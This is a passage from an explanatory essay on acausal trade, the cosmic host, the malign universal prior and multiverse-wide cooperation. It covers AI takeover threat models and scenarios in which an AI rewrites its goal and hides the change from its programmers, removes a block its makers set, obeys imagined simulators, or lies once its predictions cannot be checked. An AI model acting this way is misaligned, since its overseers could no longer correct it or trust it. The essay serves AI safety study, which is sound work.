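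Bostrom illustrates how much it would pay with an AI that controls 100 billion galaxies, using a γ of 0.1. Assume that *U*₁ is the number of galaxies it keeps for paperclips, and that no alien would build a cookie without a trade. If the AI keeps everything, its utility is 100 billion. If it gives away *x* galaxies and 1% of alien AIs build cookies in return, its utility is

(100 billion − *x*) × (1 + 0.1 × 0.01), or (100 billion − *x*) × 1.001.

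This is an improvement as long as *x* is less than about 100 million. Bostrom gives the figure as a billion, which is ten times too high for his own formula and would be roughly right if γ were 1. He then assumes that the aliens capture only 1% of the gains, that only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have only 1% of the say within that group. The corrected result is a hundred galaxies for humanity, not a thousand:

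| | Bostrom's figures | Recalculated from his formula |
|---|---|---|
| Most the AI would pay for 1% of aliens to build cookies | 1 billion galaxies | 100 million galaxies |
| Amount the aliens capture | 10 million | 1 million |
| Portion going to AIs with some human-friendly values | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Portion those AIs use for humans | 1,000 | 100 |

The mistake hardly weakens the argument, since a hundred galaxies is far more than the single planet Matolcsi asked for. Even if only one alien AI in a million had any sympathy for humans, the last line would be a hundredth of a galaxy, which could still contain a billion stars. But the percentages are invented, and humanity gets nothing if any of them is zero.

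Under the formula, the AI will also never give up more than γ/(1 + γ) of its galaxies, or one-eleventh when γ is 0.1, however many aliens build cookies. If the designers succeed in loading CEV, that share is the most they can lose by including the insurance.

### Copies, free riders and human DNA

The plan can fail if *U*₂ is poorly chosen. Bostrom's first candidate, the fraction of Hubble volumes that contain a cookie, doesn't work if intelligent life is extremely rare. If only one Hubble volume in 10²⁰⁰ contains a superintelligence, all the superintelligences together can raise *U*₂ by only 10⁻²⁰⁰. An AI that can score up to 100 on its main goal would then gain at most 10⁻¹⁹⁹ from all those cookies, so it would reasonably ignore them.

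Counting the fraction of superintelligences that build a cookie avoids this problem but rewards copying. If one of ten alien AIs with equal influence makes 90 copies of itself, it and its copies control 91% of the cookie score. The others have the same incentive, and together the AIs might use up as many resources as the influence they are competing for is worth.

Bostrom's remedy is an origin filter that counts only superintelligences that did not arise from another superintelligence's actions, so copies add no weight. But an alien AI could still increase its own weight by preventing others from arising, and Earth's AI could raise the fraction by preventing the creation of AIs that wouldn't make cookies. Even if such interference is impossible, an AI that gives it a small probability might behave oddly in attempting it. Bostrom would therefore also exclude any AI that Earth's AI could have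 affected, including by letting it come into existence. This makes it slightly more likely that no AI qualifies, but he thought the tradeoff worthwhile.

Other filters would select the alien AIs whose preferences are most worth following. If AIs that began as brain emulations tended to be kinder than AIs that emerged from genetic algorithms, designers could count only the first kind. Bostrom offers this only as an illustration. A filter for "human-friendly values" would be ideal, but designers who could program one would have little need for the Hail Mary approach.

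One possible filter fails whether the universe is small or large. The cookie could be a file of the human genome, with some tolerance for variation, so that only AIs from human-like species would know how to make it. In a small universe, probably no other species shares human DNA, so nobody can make the cookie. A universe large enough to contain such species also contains countless others, and some of their AIs will want files of almost every possible genome. An advanced AI of any origin could then make a random genome file and expect to please somebody, so the filter no longer favours AIs with human-like ancestors.

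A very large universe is a problem for any recipe. Earth's AI has a limited amount of influence to give away, and as more aliens compete for it, the value of each one's share falls towards the value of the resources needed to make a cookie. At that point, making cookies uses up all the gains from trade. Bostrom would limit the AI's "catchment area" to a fixed number of the closest alien AIs, where closeness might include similarity as well as distance. A fixed volume of space would be a worse choice, because nobody knows whether it would contain a trillion alien AIs or none.

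There may also be many AIs offering influence in return for cookies. If the aliens would make the right kind of cookie for somebody else anyway, Earth's AI has no reason to give them influence. Every AI in its position can reason this way, so each might offer to trade with only a tiny probability. Bostrom proposes an exclusivity clause, under which a cookie counts only if somebody made it specifically to trade with Earth's AI. He suggests testing this by asking whether there is one more cookie of the chosen type than there would have been if Earth's AI had wanted a different type.

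This clause is hard to reconcile with the earlier allowance for guessing. If an alien makes a septillion kinds of file because it can't tell which one Earth's AI wants, it would have made the same files whatever that AI wanted, so none of them would pass the test. To earn anything, the alien would have to predict this particular AI's recipe, which brings back much of the difficulty that an easily guessed cookie was supposed to remove.

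Bostrom also considered encouraging trade by making the AI value things more the earlier they happen, so that it would give older AIs something in return for having built what it wanted. Ordinary exponential discounting gives absurd results over billions of years. If a paperclip is worth 1% more for each year earlier that it exists, one made a billion years ago is worth more than 10 to the power of four million times as much as one made today. The AI would become obsessed with wildly improbable ways of trading with the very early universe. A discount that levels off would avoid this, but it wouldn't stop aliens from using as many resources to win the trade as they expect to gain from it.

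### Cooperation, kindness and code

Bostrom acknowledges that the plan works only if trade between distant AIs generally settles into cooperation, but he says any good future may depend on this, whether or not anyone tries a Hail Mary. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI that wants distant cookies gives hostile minds elsewhere something to withhold, while one that cared only about its own region could ignore those minds.

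The formula also specifies the AI's goal but not its decision theory. An AI that used causal decision theory would give nothing away, however much it wanted cookies. Besides getting the goal right, designers would have to give the AI a suitable decision theory or trust it to adopt one by itself.

It is harder to assess how kind distant AIs would be. Bostrom hopes that some will give weight to the interests of existing individuals, or will think that superintelligences ought to respect the biological civilisations that produced them. In the galaxy example, he assumes that all the others are indifferent to humans on balance. If AIs that dislike creatures like us gained as much influence through trade as the friendly ones, they could cancel out the entire gain of a hundred galaxies. Timing also matters, because people alive today benefit only if the AI works out what its trading partners want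 before it has taken Earth apart, or if it keeps enough information to restore them afterwards.

Some people working on AI risk still take this kind of help into account. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* says a misaligned AI might keep humans alive because it cares about them a little, or because it is compensated by aliens it meets or by distant agents trading acausally. The post's guess is that a takeover would kill, on average, about half of the people alive at the time, with a 25% chance of extinction. These numbers combine all the reasons an AI might spare people, so they don't show how much acausal compensation contributes.

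The most serious doubt concerns programming. The plan was very attractive because a data file is much easier to specify than human values. But to calculate *U*₂, the AI also has to recognise superintelligences, tell which ones arose independently, measure which are closest, and judge what they would have done if the AI had wanted a different cookie. Bostrom advised using as few concepts as possible, and each repair adds another. With all the repairs, designers need an agent detector and a theory of hypothetical situations, the main things that made the version with the imaginary message so hard to build.

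AI development has also taken a different course from the one Bostrom was planning for. Companies train large neural networks on data and feedback, and don't write out a utility function that they could add a cookie term to. They might try to train a network to pursue cookies, but they would be as unsure of what it had learned as they would be with any other goal.

### Mixing several goals

Bostrom thought there were reasons to mix goals even without any trade, an approach he called utility diversification. He compared choosing a goal to choosing a prior. An AI with a single prior can never learn a truth to which that prior assigns zero probability. A mixture of several priors is safer, and does little harm if the AI is good at gathering evidence. If human values are resource-satiable, giving them some weight in the AI's goal may likewise matter more than excluding everything else. Designers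 would have to leave out anything cruel or hostile to humans, but a merely pointless component would only dilute the result.

This reasoning is weaker for values that are never satisfied. For a classical utilitarian, one more happy mind adds as much value to a world of ten billion as to a world of ten, so giving away half of the resources loses half of the value. Diversification could still help if one structure can serve two goals. Suppose the designers know that duck-like things are valuable, but can't decide whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. If they pick one at random, they have a 50% chance of a world with no value. If the AI aims at both and finds a design that does 90% as well on each, they get 90% of the possible value either way. Telling the AI to find out what "duck-like" means would be better still, and Bostrom regarded the mixture as a fallback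 in case nobody could program that.

### The cosmic host

In 2014 Bostrom mentioned only briefly that distant AIs might deserve some influence as a matter of fairness. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024) made this its main subject. The "cosmic host" is the entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. Its members might be simulators, superintelligences, galaxy-spanning civilisations, or gods.

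Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because there are several independent ways for one to exist. We might be in a simulation, or the universe might be very large. Some theories in physics also imply a vast number of other universes, and many religions describe a being that would qualify. Humans might even create members of the host.

The host could influence places beyond its reach much as aliens earn influence with cookies. Its members might also come to share norms, either because advanced societies tend to develop similar values or because they model one another and coordinate.

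Bostrom argues that humans would have prudential reasons to respect such norms, since the host's behaviour might affect us, and moral reasons as well. For example, if several people in a sleeping compartment want the window open, a fellow passenger has some reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to overrule them. And if there are moral truths, beings that know far more than humans about everything else probably know more about those too. Bostrom therefore thinks that any superintelligence humans build should be a "good cosmic citizen". It might keep some resources for its makers' purposes, but it shouldn't decide for itself how large a share they deserve. The host might count votes by person, by civilisation or by joule of energy, and Bostrom says we shouldn't insist on the system we happen to like.

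In Bostrom's 2014 Hail Mary proposal, humans would let distant AIs influence Earth's AI in exchange for help. By 2024 his view had changed considerably, and he held that humans owe the host some deference whether or not they get anything back. He even suggests that game theory "may be morally suspect".

Easily satisfied goals still matter in the later paper. Bostrom thinks the host may care less about what a new AI wants than about how cooperative it is, which depends on its decision theory and on how easily limited resources can satisfy its goals. Humans seem promising because they would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. If misaligned AIs usually want everything, the host has a reason to hope that humans solve alignment. It might also be technically easier to give an AI a modest goal than to align it fully with human wishes.

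But Bostrom also considers a host made up mostly of AIs that escaped their makers' control. If such AIs tend to end up with the same goal, the host may prefer humanity to fail at alignment too. He mentions this as one possibility among several, but it is a strong objection to deference. Pleasing a coalition of paperclip maximisers might be prudent, but it is hard to see why it would be a moral duty.

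The paper also implies that the host may dislike delays to AI that make superintelligence less likely ever to arrive, because the host can influence a region better once a superintelligence there can work out the host's norms and act on them. Bostrom compares two six-month pauses. In one, a developer with a year's lead stops to check its safety measures, and the pause ends before long because competitors are catching up. In the other, campaigners win a worldwide ban on running advanced models, and public hostility and new enforcement agencies may then make the ban permanent. He thinks the host would object more to the ban.

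### Doubts about the host

*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) breaks Bostrom's case into five assumptions, each of which depends on the ones before it. Alien civilisations and superintelligences must be rational in some recognisable sense; some of them must coordinate on a large scale; they must have stable preferences about the whole cosmos; some of those preferences must give humans a reason to comply; and a superintelligence must be able to discover these preferences.

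The post gives several reasons why advanced civilisations might not want to influence anyone. They might hide for fear of attack, or refuse to interfere on principle. They might shut down most of their activity for billions of years, until the universe is colder and computation takes less energy. The post also distinguishes norms from domination, in which a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort. If the host is just the strongest civilisation, humans may have prudential reasons to obey it, but their moral reasons are weaker.

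The post's most practical criticism is that humility doesn't help much when nobody knows what the norms are. Under the cookie plan, aliens at least know exactly what to do. A good cosmic citizen has to discover who the host is and what it wants, which may be impossible by pure reasoning without astronomical evidence. The post offers some candidate norms, including accurate beliefs, caution about irreversible steps and priority for preventing extreme suffering.

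It also tentatively suggests a bargain. Humans could agree to build an AI that respects cosmic norms, and the AI could spare them in return, giving up very little on a cosmic scale. For this to work, the AI must think it fairly likely that other AIs exist, care about what they do, and regard its treatment of its makers as evidence of how they treat theirs. The last condition is the basis of multiverse-wide cooperation, which does not require particular partners to exchange favours.

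A follow-up by the same researcher, *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026), tested whether language models would defer to a cosmic host when told to. The researcher used AI models to write "constitutions", lists of principles for a superintelligence, that assumed either a 10% or a 90% probability that the host exists. Other models then read one of these and chose what to do in 30 stories based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each story, a model could put human welfare first, put reducing suffering first, or follow the host's wishes.

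Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host 18% of the time without a constitution and 35% of the time with the 90% version. The 10% version lowered its score by 15 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 moved only 3 points towards the host under the 90% version and mostly kept its preference for human welfare, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 became less likely to choose the host.

To test whether mentioning aliens caused the shift, the researcher wrote another constitution that left them out and kept only the advice to choose policies as if for every similar agent. Gemini 3 Pro then moved even further towards the host, by 25 points. This suggests that it was responding to the decision theory, although the new constitution also dropped the rule that preventing severe suffering comes first. That rule had a visible effect in the story "Empathy Engine", where serving the host meant letting trillions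 of simulated beings suffer. Several models that chose the host without a constitution switched to preventing the suffering when they read the 90% version.

The researcher ran most of the tests only three times, and all the models have since been superseded. The instructions were in the models' prompts, so the results show how these models interpreted a text, not whether training could give an AI a lasting loyalty to distant minds. In longer conversations, the models were better at criticising the host than at defending it. One Claude model, assigned to sympathise with the idea, gave up its position within about 24 turns. A Gemini model described a "False God Exploit", in which an AI's deference to a cosmic authority gives attackers a way to control it.

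## Distant superintelligences as a security threat

Bostrom's Hail Mary plan needs an AI that thinks hard about what distant AIs want. Yudkowsky thought a first AI should not do this. Distant minds can influence an AI only if it considers them, and an AI that predicts them in detail may respond to what it predicts. He set out the worry on Arbital, an online reference site for which he wrote many pages about AI safety.

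Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* lists four things that could go wrong if an AI thinks about alien civilisations that might contain superintelligences or run simulations:

1. The AI might model a hostile superintelligence so closely that it is in effect running one, and the simulated mind might find a way out.
2. The AI might decide that it is probably in a simulation. It would then believe that the true causes of everything it observes are whatever the simulators want them to be.
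3. The AI might give in to blackmail. For example, it might predict that a paperclip maximiser will do something terrible unless it rewrites its own goal to favour paperclips and hides the change from its programmers.
4. A detailed model of an alien civilisation might contain thinking beings, and the AI could wrong them by how it treats the model. Yudkowsky calls this "mindcrime".

### Changing who the AI thinks it works for

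Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, which Yudkowsky and others last edited in March 2016, explains the danger from simulations. Some designers want an AI to do what its programmers mean, not just what they type. Such an AI receives keystrokes, infers that people are causing them, and tries to work out what those people want. Its goal therefore refers to the causes of its inputs, which it can only infer, so if its beliefs about those causes change, what it tries to do also changes.

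Suppose a distant superintelligence wants paperclips. It runs 999 copies of Earth's AI, each receiving the same keystrokes as the real one, but from simulated programmers who want paperclips. Earth's AI works out that this is happening but can't tell whether it is one of the copies, so it assigns a 99.9% probability to being one. It concludes that the people at its keyboard almost certainly want paperclips. It starts making paperclips on Earth, although nobody has changed its code and it is still trying to obey its programmers.

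The 99.9% comes from treating the original and the copies as equally likely. Elga's argument supports this if the copies are running in a distant part of the same universe.

The page cites Nelson's proposal as a precedent, but that proposal would give a rogue AI a reason to pursue its existing goal differently. The attacker here offers the AI nothing and instead changes what it believes its goal to be. A paperclip maximiser would be much harder to redirect this way because it doesn't have to learn its goal from anyone. The AIs most at risk are those designed to learn their goals from humans.

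No signal passes between the two AIs. As Yudkowsky points out, the harm comes from the Earth AI's own model of the distant superintelligence. The distant superintelligence uses a logical decision theory, so it chooses as if it were also determining what Earth's AI predicts about it. It would prefer Earth's AI to believe the copies exist without having to run any. But running a copy of a young AI takes little computation, and the potential gain is everything that AI might ever control.

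Yudkowsky expects the attack to work by default if three conditions hold:

- The AI reasons about what causes its inputs, treating itself as part of the physical world.
- It believes that distant superintelligences probably use logical decision theories and care about what happens in its part of the universe.
- Somebody can change what it tries to do by changing its beliefs about its surroundings.

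Designers can't do much about the first condition, since an AI that never asked where its data came from would be of little use. For the third, Yudkowsky advised caution about any design in which a change of belief alone could cause a catastrophe. The programmers could have a switch that acts on the AI directly. A distant superintelligence might convince the AI that somebody else was pressing the switch, but not that nobody had pressed it. He also hoped for alarms that would sound when the AI began imagining distant superintelligences working out how to hack it.

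Christiano, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote the FairBot paper, had raised the problem as a security issue before Yudkowsky wrote about it. In the comments, he asked Yudkowsky not to name the problem after him. He thought it had been clear to several other people, probably including Roko, and he sympathised with AI researchers who saw such things as a distraction from more pressing problems.

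### Whether an AI can ignore aliens

Yudkowsky's main advice was to build the first AI so that it "just does not think about aliens, period". He made an exception for what he called a Sovereign, an AI that acts on its own judgement across the whole world. Nobody knew of a task that would require a more limited AI to think about distant superintelligences, so he thought the restriction would sacrifice little. But he recognised that a capable AI would come across the subject by itself, perhaps while trying to explain why humans have seen no sign of aliens (the Fermi paradox). Its designers would then have to block a line of thought that it had good reasons to pursue.

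Christiano also replied under the page that the first danger, the simulated superintelligence that escapes, was "really unconcerning". *distant SIs*, a copy of the page that preserves the commenters' names, attributes the comment to him. He thought a project would use detailed speculation about aliens to make its AI more capable only if its ordinary methods were making almost no progress, and a project that slow would fail for other reasons. An AI with so much computing power would also be thinking about how to think, so the important question was whether it judged its own weaknesses accurately, a problem that designers have to solve anyway. He added that people who raise crazy-sounding concerns need unusually solid arguments, or AI researchers will stop listening to real concerns.

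Yudkowsky answered that he had in mind a very powerful AI with deliberately modest goals, which uses only a fraction of its abilities. If it models a smaller but hostile mind without such limits, that mind might defeat it. He agreed that he wouldn't lead with this problem when talking to people who already found it hard to take AI risk seriously. His answer deals with Christiano's first point, because an AI with modest goals could have plenty of spare capacity for imagining aliens even if its makers gained nothing from this, but it doesn't show that such an AI would imagine one in enough detail to be dangerous.

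A commenter on the second page said it was futile to try to stop a sophisticated AI from considering scenarios that humans can already imagine. A later post, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, uses a story to show how such a restriction might fail. People build an AI for the limited task of putting two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate, and they prevent it from thinking about distant superintelligences. The AI reads Vernor Vinge's *True Names*, in which hackers hunt an opponent whose slow replies suggest that its signals may come from outside Earth. The AI then starts to wonder whether the people instructing it are what they seem.

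While checking, the AI notices that it has trouble thinking about one subject. Its makers probably blocked the subject with good intentions, but a distant superintelligence that had already taken control and was posing as humanity would also want it blocked. The AI decides that its duty to the real humans requires it to remove the block, but nobody has prepared it for what it might think afterward.

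The post concludes that designers should instead make the AI able to think about distant minds without falling under their influence. It calls this ability a "logical immune system" but offers no method for building one. The story is a good reason not to rely on blocking such thoughts in an AI that inspects its own thinking. It does not establish the comparison in the title, because nobody knows how to build a logical immune system and so nobody can say how hard that would be.

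Another possible defence is to let the AI make mistakes and learn from them. A commenter on the second page wrote that if the AI only occasionally acts on the belief that it is in a simulation, people can correct it each time, as long as no small group of mistakes is catastrophic. That is difficult to guarantee, because all of the AI's prediction systems might make the same mistake at once. An AI that is 99.999% sure it is in a simulation might make tens of thousands of mistakes. The commenter thought such an AI had failed to learn, because a hundred wrong predictions that it was in a simulation should be enough for it to conclude that it isn't.

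The reply was that the belief might not be a mistake. If an AI falls for the attack only when it correctly forecasts that a distant superintelligence is running a million copies of it, the superintelligence has a reason to run them. The belief would be true for every AI that holds it except the original, so a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would leave it in place.

### The universal prior

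Later in 2016 Christiano gave a more mathematical argument for a related danger. It concerns the universal prior, a rule for prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The rule considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability *P*(*x*) of a string of bits *x* is the total weight of the programs that print it.

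Suppose the data so far are 0101. The probability that the next bit is 0 is

*P*(01010) / (*P*(01010) + *P*(01011)).

If the programs that print 01010 had a total weight of 2⁻¹⁰ and those that print 01011 had a total weight of 2⁻¹⁴, the odds of a 0 after 0101 would be 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%.

The rule is attractive because, given enough data, no predictor that a computer could run will do much better. Any such predictor is one of the programs in the mixture, so the length of that program limits the rule's extra errors. However, no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever finish.

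The rule also does not depend on how long a program runs. Mark Xu illustrates this in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) with four programs that predict what a person will type next. The first simulates the person and the room, the second the whole Earth, and the third the universe from its beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. Simulating the whole universe takes far more computation than simulating a room, but the program may be shorter, since the early universe was simpler than any room is now. If the other universe is simpler still, the fourth program might be the shortest of all.

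Xu shows how such a detour can arise by imagining a version of the programming language Python in which one has to type every letter ten times. Python can run a piece of quoted text as a program, and the rule doesn't apply inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is therefore to type one command with each letter repeated ten times, followed by an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. Any safety feature of the modified language is then lost, because the quoted program runs in ordinary Python. Christiano worries that the shortest route to a good prediction might similarly run through somebody else's mind.

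### Agents inside short programs

A very short program can describe a universe with simple laws. If it runs for long enough, intelligent life may appear in that universe and gradually take over. The inhabitants would eventually learn that their physics is simple and realise that whatever they do contributes to the universal prior. Some might want to use this to influence other universes, where somebody might be making important decisions using the prior.

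To influence the decision-maker, distant superintelligences would have to reproduce the data it sees, somewhere in their universe where a short program might read it as output. That program keeps its weight as long as their predictions are right. When a decision they care about comes along, they can make a false prediction. This is what Christiano means when he calls the prior "malign".

Xu argues that the program contains only the laws of a universe and that the plan to deceive comes from the creatures that evolve there, so the lie doesn't have to be written into the program. This is a reply to the objection that the false prediction should put them at a large disadvantage, because a program that predicts honestly and then starts to lie seems longer than one that is always honest.

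Like the attack on Earth's AI, the plan involves no contact. Nobody even has to run the program, since an AI could reason about what the universal prior implies. The inhabitants have a reason to try it only if they choose as if their choice determined what others conclude about them. Christiano acknowledged that the argument fails if no civilisation reasons this way.

### Counting the bits

An ordinary physical explanation of some data has to do more than state the laws of physics. If the data come from a camera, the program must also pick out that camera from everything else in the universe that somebody could read data from. This may take far more bits than the laws themselves. In an invented example, the ordinary program competes with one that runs a universe of scheming aliens:

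| What the program has to specify | Ordinary program | Alien program |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of a universe | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| Where in that universe to read the output | 500 bits (the camera) | 50 bits (a place the aliens control) |
| That the aliens decide to try, a chance of about 1 in 1,000 | – | 10 bits |
| Which data the aliens copy | – | 400 bits |
| Total | 700 bits | 660 bits |

The aliens have an advantage in choosing data. The ordinary program needs 500 bits because it must distinguish the camera from 2⁵⁰⁰ alternatives, nearly all of them useless places like the inside of a star. The aliens divide their efforts among only the 2⁴⁰⁰ data streams that feed into important decisions, so they need 400 bits to pick out the camera's.

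With a lead of 40 bits, the alien program outweighs the ordinary one by about a trillion to one. Both reproduce everything the camera has recorded, so past data can't rule out either one. If their predictions about what happens next differ, the universal prior favors the alien program's prediction. The alien program loses its weight as soon as that prediction turns out to be false, but by then the AI has made its decision.

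Xu guesses at the size of the aliens' advantage. A program's length depends on the programming language, and perhaps between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior in which the aliens' own program is especially short. The aliens can concentrate on those universes. Perhaps one decision in a thousand is important, and they can ignore the rest. Together, these guesses imply a saving of 30 to 40 bits, rather than the 100 in the example. With a saving of 40 bits, the alien program would be 720 bits long, and the ordinary one would outweigh it by a million to one.

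But Xu also thinks that the aliens' universe might take very little information to describe. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes (128 bits) would be enough to specify the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule, along with a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a way to read the output. That is less than the 250 bits in the example, so the aliens would be ahead again. Nobody knows whether such a small starting pattern would be enough, and Xu's own range for a universe with agents goes up to 1,000 bytes.

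The choice of programming language is a problem for the universal prior even without aliens. Switching languages changes the length of any program by at most a fixed number of bits, because one language can always run an interpreter for the other. The difference stops mattering with enough data, but it may decide which program has the most weight when an important decision is made. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior to choose its actions. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) found that an unlucky or hostile choice of language can make it misbehave drastically.

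### Whether the aliens could do it

LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025 that defend, extend or dispute Christiano's argument. A critic on the Alignment Forum, a related site for technical research, went through the argument line by line and concluded that scheming aliens do not make up most of the prior.

The critic's main objection was that the aliens couldn't know how their actions would affect the program's output. The program writes to a tape that nobody inside the simulated universe can see, so the aliens can't find out which part of their universe it reads or how it converts what it finds there into bits. For every program that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally short one writes a 0. A place that looks special to the aliens is no more likely than any other to matter. On this view, they could do little more than try to make their whole world look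 the way they wanted observers to think worlds are.

Christiano answered that the aliens could guess where the output comes from. Their guess only has to be better than that of the people who built the camera, who never considered the question. The aliens could put their message in many places at once, such as the highest-energy events in their universe or patterns the size of stars. Very few programs would read the message, but even fewer would happen to read a particular hard drive on Earth.

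He also answered the point about swapping 0s and 1s. Suppose the camera has recorded a long string of bits, and the aliens want the next one to be a 1. They send the whole string followed by a 1, using photons of one frequency for 0 and another for 1. A program that swaps the two frequencies gets the entire string wrong, not just the last bit, so it has already lost its weight. Every program that has got the string right so far will also print the 1. This defeats the symmetry argument, provided the aliens know what the camera recorded.

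The critic then proposed a competitor to the aliens. If it helps to concentrate on data that matter to important decisions, a short program could do that directly, without anybody in it who might lie. The critic guessed that this would take 30 bits. The alien route would take 96:

- 18 for agents to evolve;
- 18 for the program not to have started its output before they are ready;
- 40 for them to guess correctly where it reads from;
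- 15 for them to decide to copy important data;
- 5 for them to lie in the end.

The honest program would therefore be ahead by 66 bits. During the exchange the critic reduced the 40 bits to 25, which still left the honest program ahead by 51 bits, or about two million billion to one.

Christiano and the critic disagreed about the lengths of programs that nobody has written. Christiano thought it extremely likely that the aliens had the easier task. The honest program must define an important decision, whereas the aliens can recognise one when they see it, and their program only has to look for a conspicuous pattern of the kind they could make. The critic's last two figures imply that only one civilisation in a million would try, which Christiano found surprising but not indefensible. His main remaining doubt was whether any sophisticated civilisation would be motivated to do it.

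If many civilisations attempt this, their efforts might cancel out. Xu suggests that a hundred of them could each act with 1% probability, so that each would get a hundredth of the influence on average. Christiano expected them to reach a bargain and use their influence for a compromise between their values. In either case, the attack would depend on acausal cooperation.

### The problem of computing power

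In 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist raised a different objection. No computer can calculate the universal prior, so the aliens, who live inside a computer program, can't use it or simulate anybody who does. At best they can study some simpler procedure that resembles it, but somebody has to show that what works on the simpler procedure also works on the universal prior.

Even the simpler procedure is a problem for the aliens. To resemble the universal prior, it has to run many programs, including the one that contains the aliens. When the aliens simulate somebody using it, their simulation therefore contains a slower simulation of themselves, which can never catch up with their present. By the time the simulated user reads their output, the aliens produced that output long ago and can't change it.

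Commenters replied that people often influence a process without simulating it. If a government consults ten experts, one of them can guess what will make officials trust her more than the others without simulating the government. Critch similarly says of acausal trade that arguments take less computation than simulations. Nostalgebraist had allowed that the aliens might use inference instead of simulating every step, but thought that choosing which false prediction to make would require forecasting another world over a very long time.

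The objection is stronger against predictors that somebody could build. Any usable method has to exclude programs that take too long, and nostalgebraist argues that a sensible one would favour fast programs even among those it had time to run. A program that simulates a universe until life evolves, and then waits for that life to simulate other universes, would be among the first excluded. It could affect only a predictor with far more computing power than the aliens have.

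### An attack or a correct belief

The weight that the universal prior gives to the aliens might also be justified. If a civilisation really were simulating many worlds and interfering after important decisions, a good reasoner should allow for it. The mathematician Cole Wyeth used to reject Christiano's argument for this reason, but partly changed position in 2025 after discussing it with other researchers at a conference.

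Wyeth's view changed because the universal prior does not represent the predictor itself. The prior models the data as coming from a universe observed from outside, without assuming that the predictor runs on a computer in that universe. It therefore includes no initial expectation that the data come from an intelligent machine's sensors rather than, say, a cloud of dust. Evidence that they do come from such sensors favours hypotheses that explain this, and the hypothesis that aliens simulate only decision-makers explains it very well. A reasoner that knew from the start that it was a physical machine would not be surprised by this evidence, so it would give the alien hypothesis less credit.

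Wyeth compares this to a bad argument for God. Someone who thinks of minds as separate from the physical world might be amazed to be a thinking being and not a rock, and conclude that a thinking creator must have wanted them to exist. The comparison shows how an inference can be mistaken without an obvious error in logic. Wyeth still doubts that the universal prior is malign in practice. The aliens would have to satisfy a long list of conditions, and their hypothesis loses weight every time an important decision passes without interference. But this loss of weight could take many years, and the fear of interference might affect the predictor's decisions in the meantime.

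Matolcsi, whose plan for saving Earth also depends on an AI's doubts about whether it is real, thinks the universal prior is mostly unnecessary to Christiano's argument. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), he says a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff's rule. If he is right, fixing the flaw Wyeth identified wouldn't remove the danger, because an AI with a better prior might still conclude that somebody is simulating it. Christiano's argument would then be close to Yudkowsky's, and the same AIs would be vulnerable to both.

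A commenter on Christiano's post explained why. An updateless AI that already knows its goal can act as if it were outside any simulation, since its copies outside have much more influence over the universe. An AI that is still learning its goal from people can't protect itself so easily. The commenter called the distant superintelligence Mu and imagined it persuading the AI that the figures it observes are "mumans", which behave just like humans but share Mu's values. The AI would then learn Mu's values while believing it was learning the right ones.

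Another reader asked why the AI couldn't disregard every hypothesis in which it is in a simulation. Such hypotheses are hard to define precisely enough to exclude them and nothing else. An AI would also find it hard to adopt a policy of refusing to do what simulators want, because it would first have to recognise that simulators are involved. A malign hypothesis would look to it like any other belief about the consequences of its actions.

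### Predictors that people can build

Nobody has built or could build an AI that uses the universal prior. Present-day neural networks have far too little computing power to simulate a universe until civilisations evolve in it. One LessWrong commenter also expected an AI developed from language models to reason about its situation with general good judgement and, much as people do, to give little weight to the possibility of far-fetched simulators.

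It is easy to define a computable substitute that considers only programs up to a certain length and stops each one after a fixed time. One researcher who favours this approach points out that it keeps most of the universal prior's guarantees, since its total error is limited in much the same way. The time limit rules out both the aliens and a full simulation of our own universe, so the programs that do best will be shortcuts and approximations, as most scientific models are.

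Christiano thought that one part of his argument might still apply to neural networks. Like the universal prior, a network can represent a huge variety of predictors, and the first one that training finds might be a system that pursues a goal and has learned to predict well because this serves the goal. Such a system would not need a universe of its own. It could make accurate predictions while people could check them, and false ones once they couldn't. Christiano was unsure how serious this would be in practice. He preferred to give the AI a good enough prior at the outset that no system inside it could predict better than it does. Limiting total error would not be enough, because a program could stay well within the limit and still make one false prediction at a moment of its own choosing.

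## Oesterheld's multiverse-wide cooperation

Yudkowsky wanted the first AI not to think about distant minds. Caspar Oesterheld, then at the Foundational Research Institute, proposed a way to cooperate with such minds without modeling any particular one. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) argued that people who care about the whole universe should help the values of distant agents who reason as they do, because this is evidence that those agents are helping theirs. Oesterheld called the idea multiverse-wide superrationality, though later writers mostly call it evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

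### From a donation game to the universe

The argument starts from a variant of Hofstadter's experiments. Twenty people who can't communicate each receive a letter. Anyone who replies "C" gives each of the other nineteen $2, and anyone who replies "D" gets $5. A player always gets $5 more by replying D, but everyone gets only $5 if all reply D, compared with $38 if all reply C. If the letter adds that all twenty think alike about such odd problems, a player who replies C can expect most of the others to do the same.

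Oesterheld accepts that this reasoning rarely matters between people on Earth, who have better evidence about one another than their own choices. In one of the paper's stories, a postal worker with a nearly perfect record of predicting replies tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice then gives almost no further evidence about the others, so the player defects. The postal worker tells everyone something similar, so the prediction comes true. Nobody can get such information from beyond the observable universe, so a person's own choice may be some of the best evidence about what people there choose.

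The extension to distant agents has four premises:

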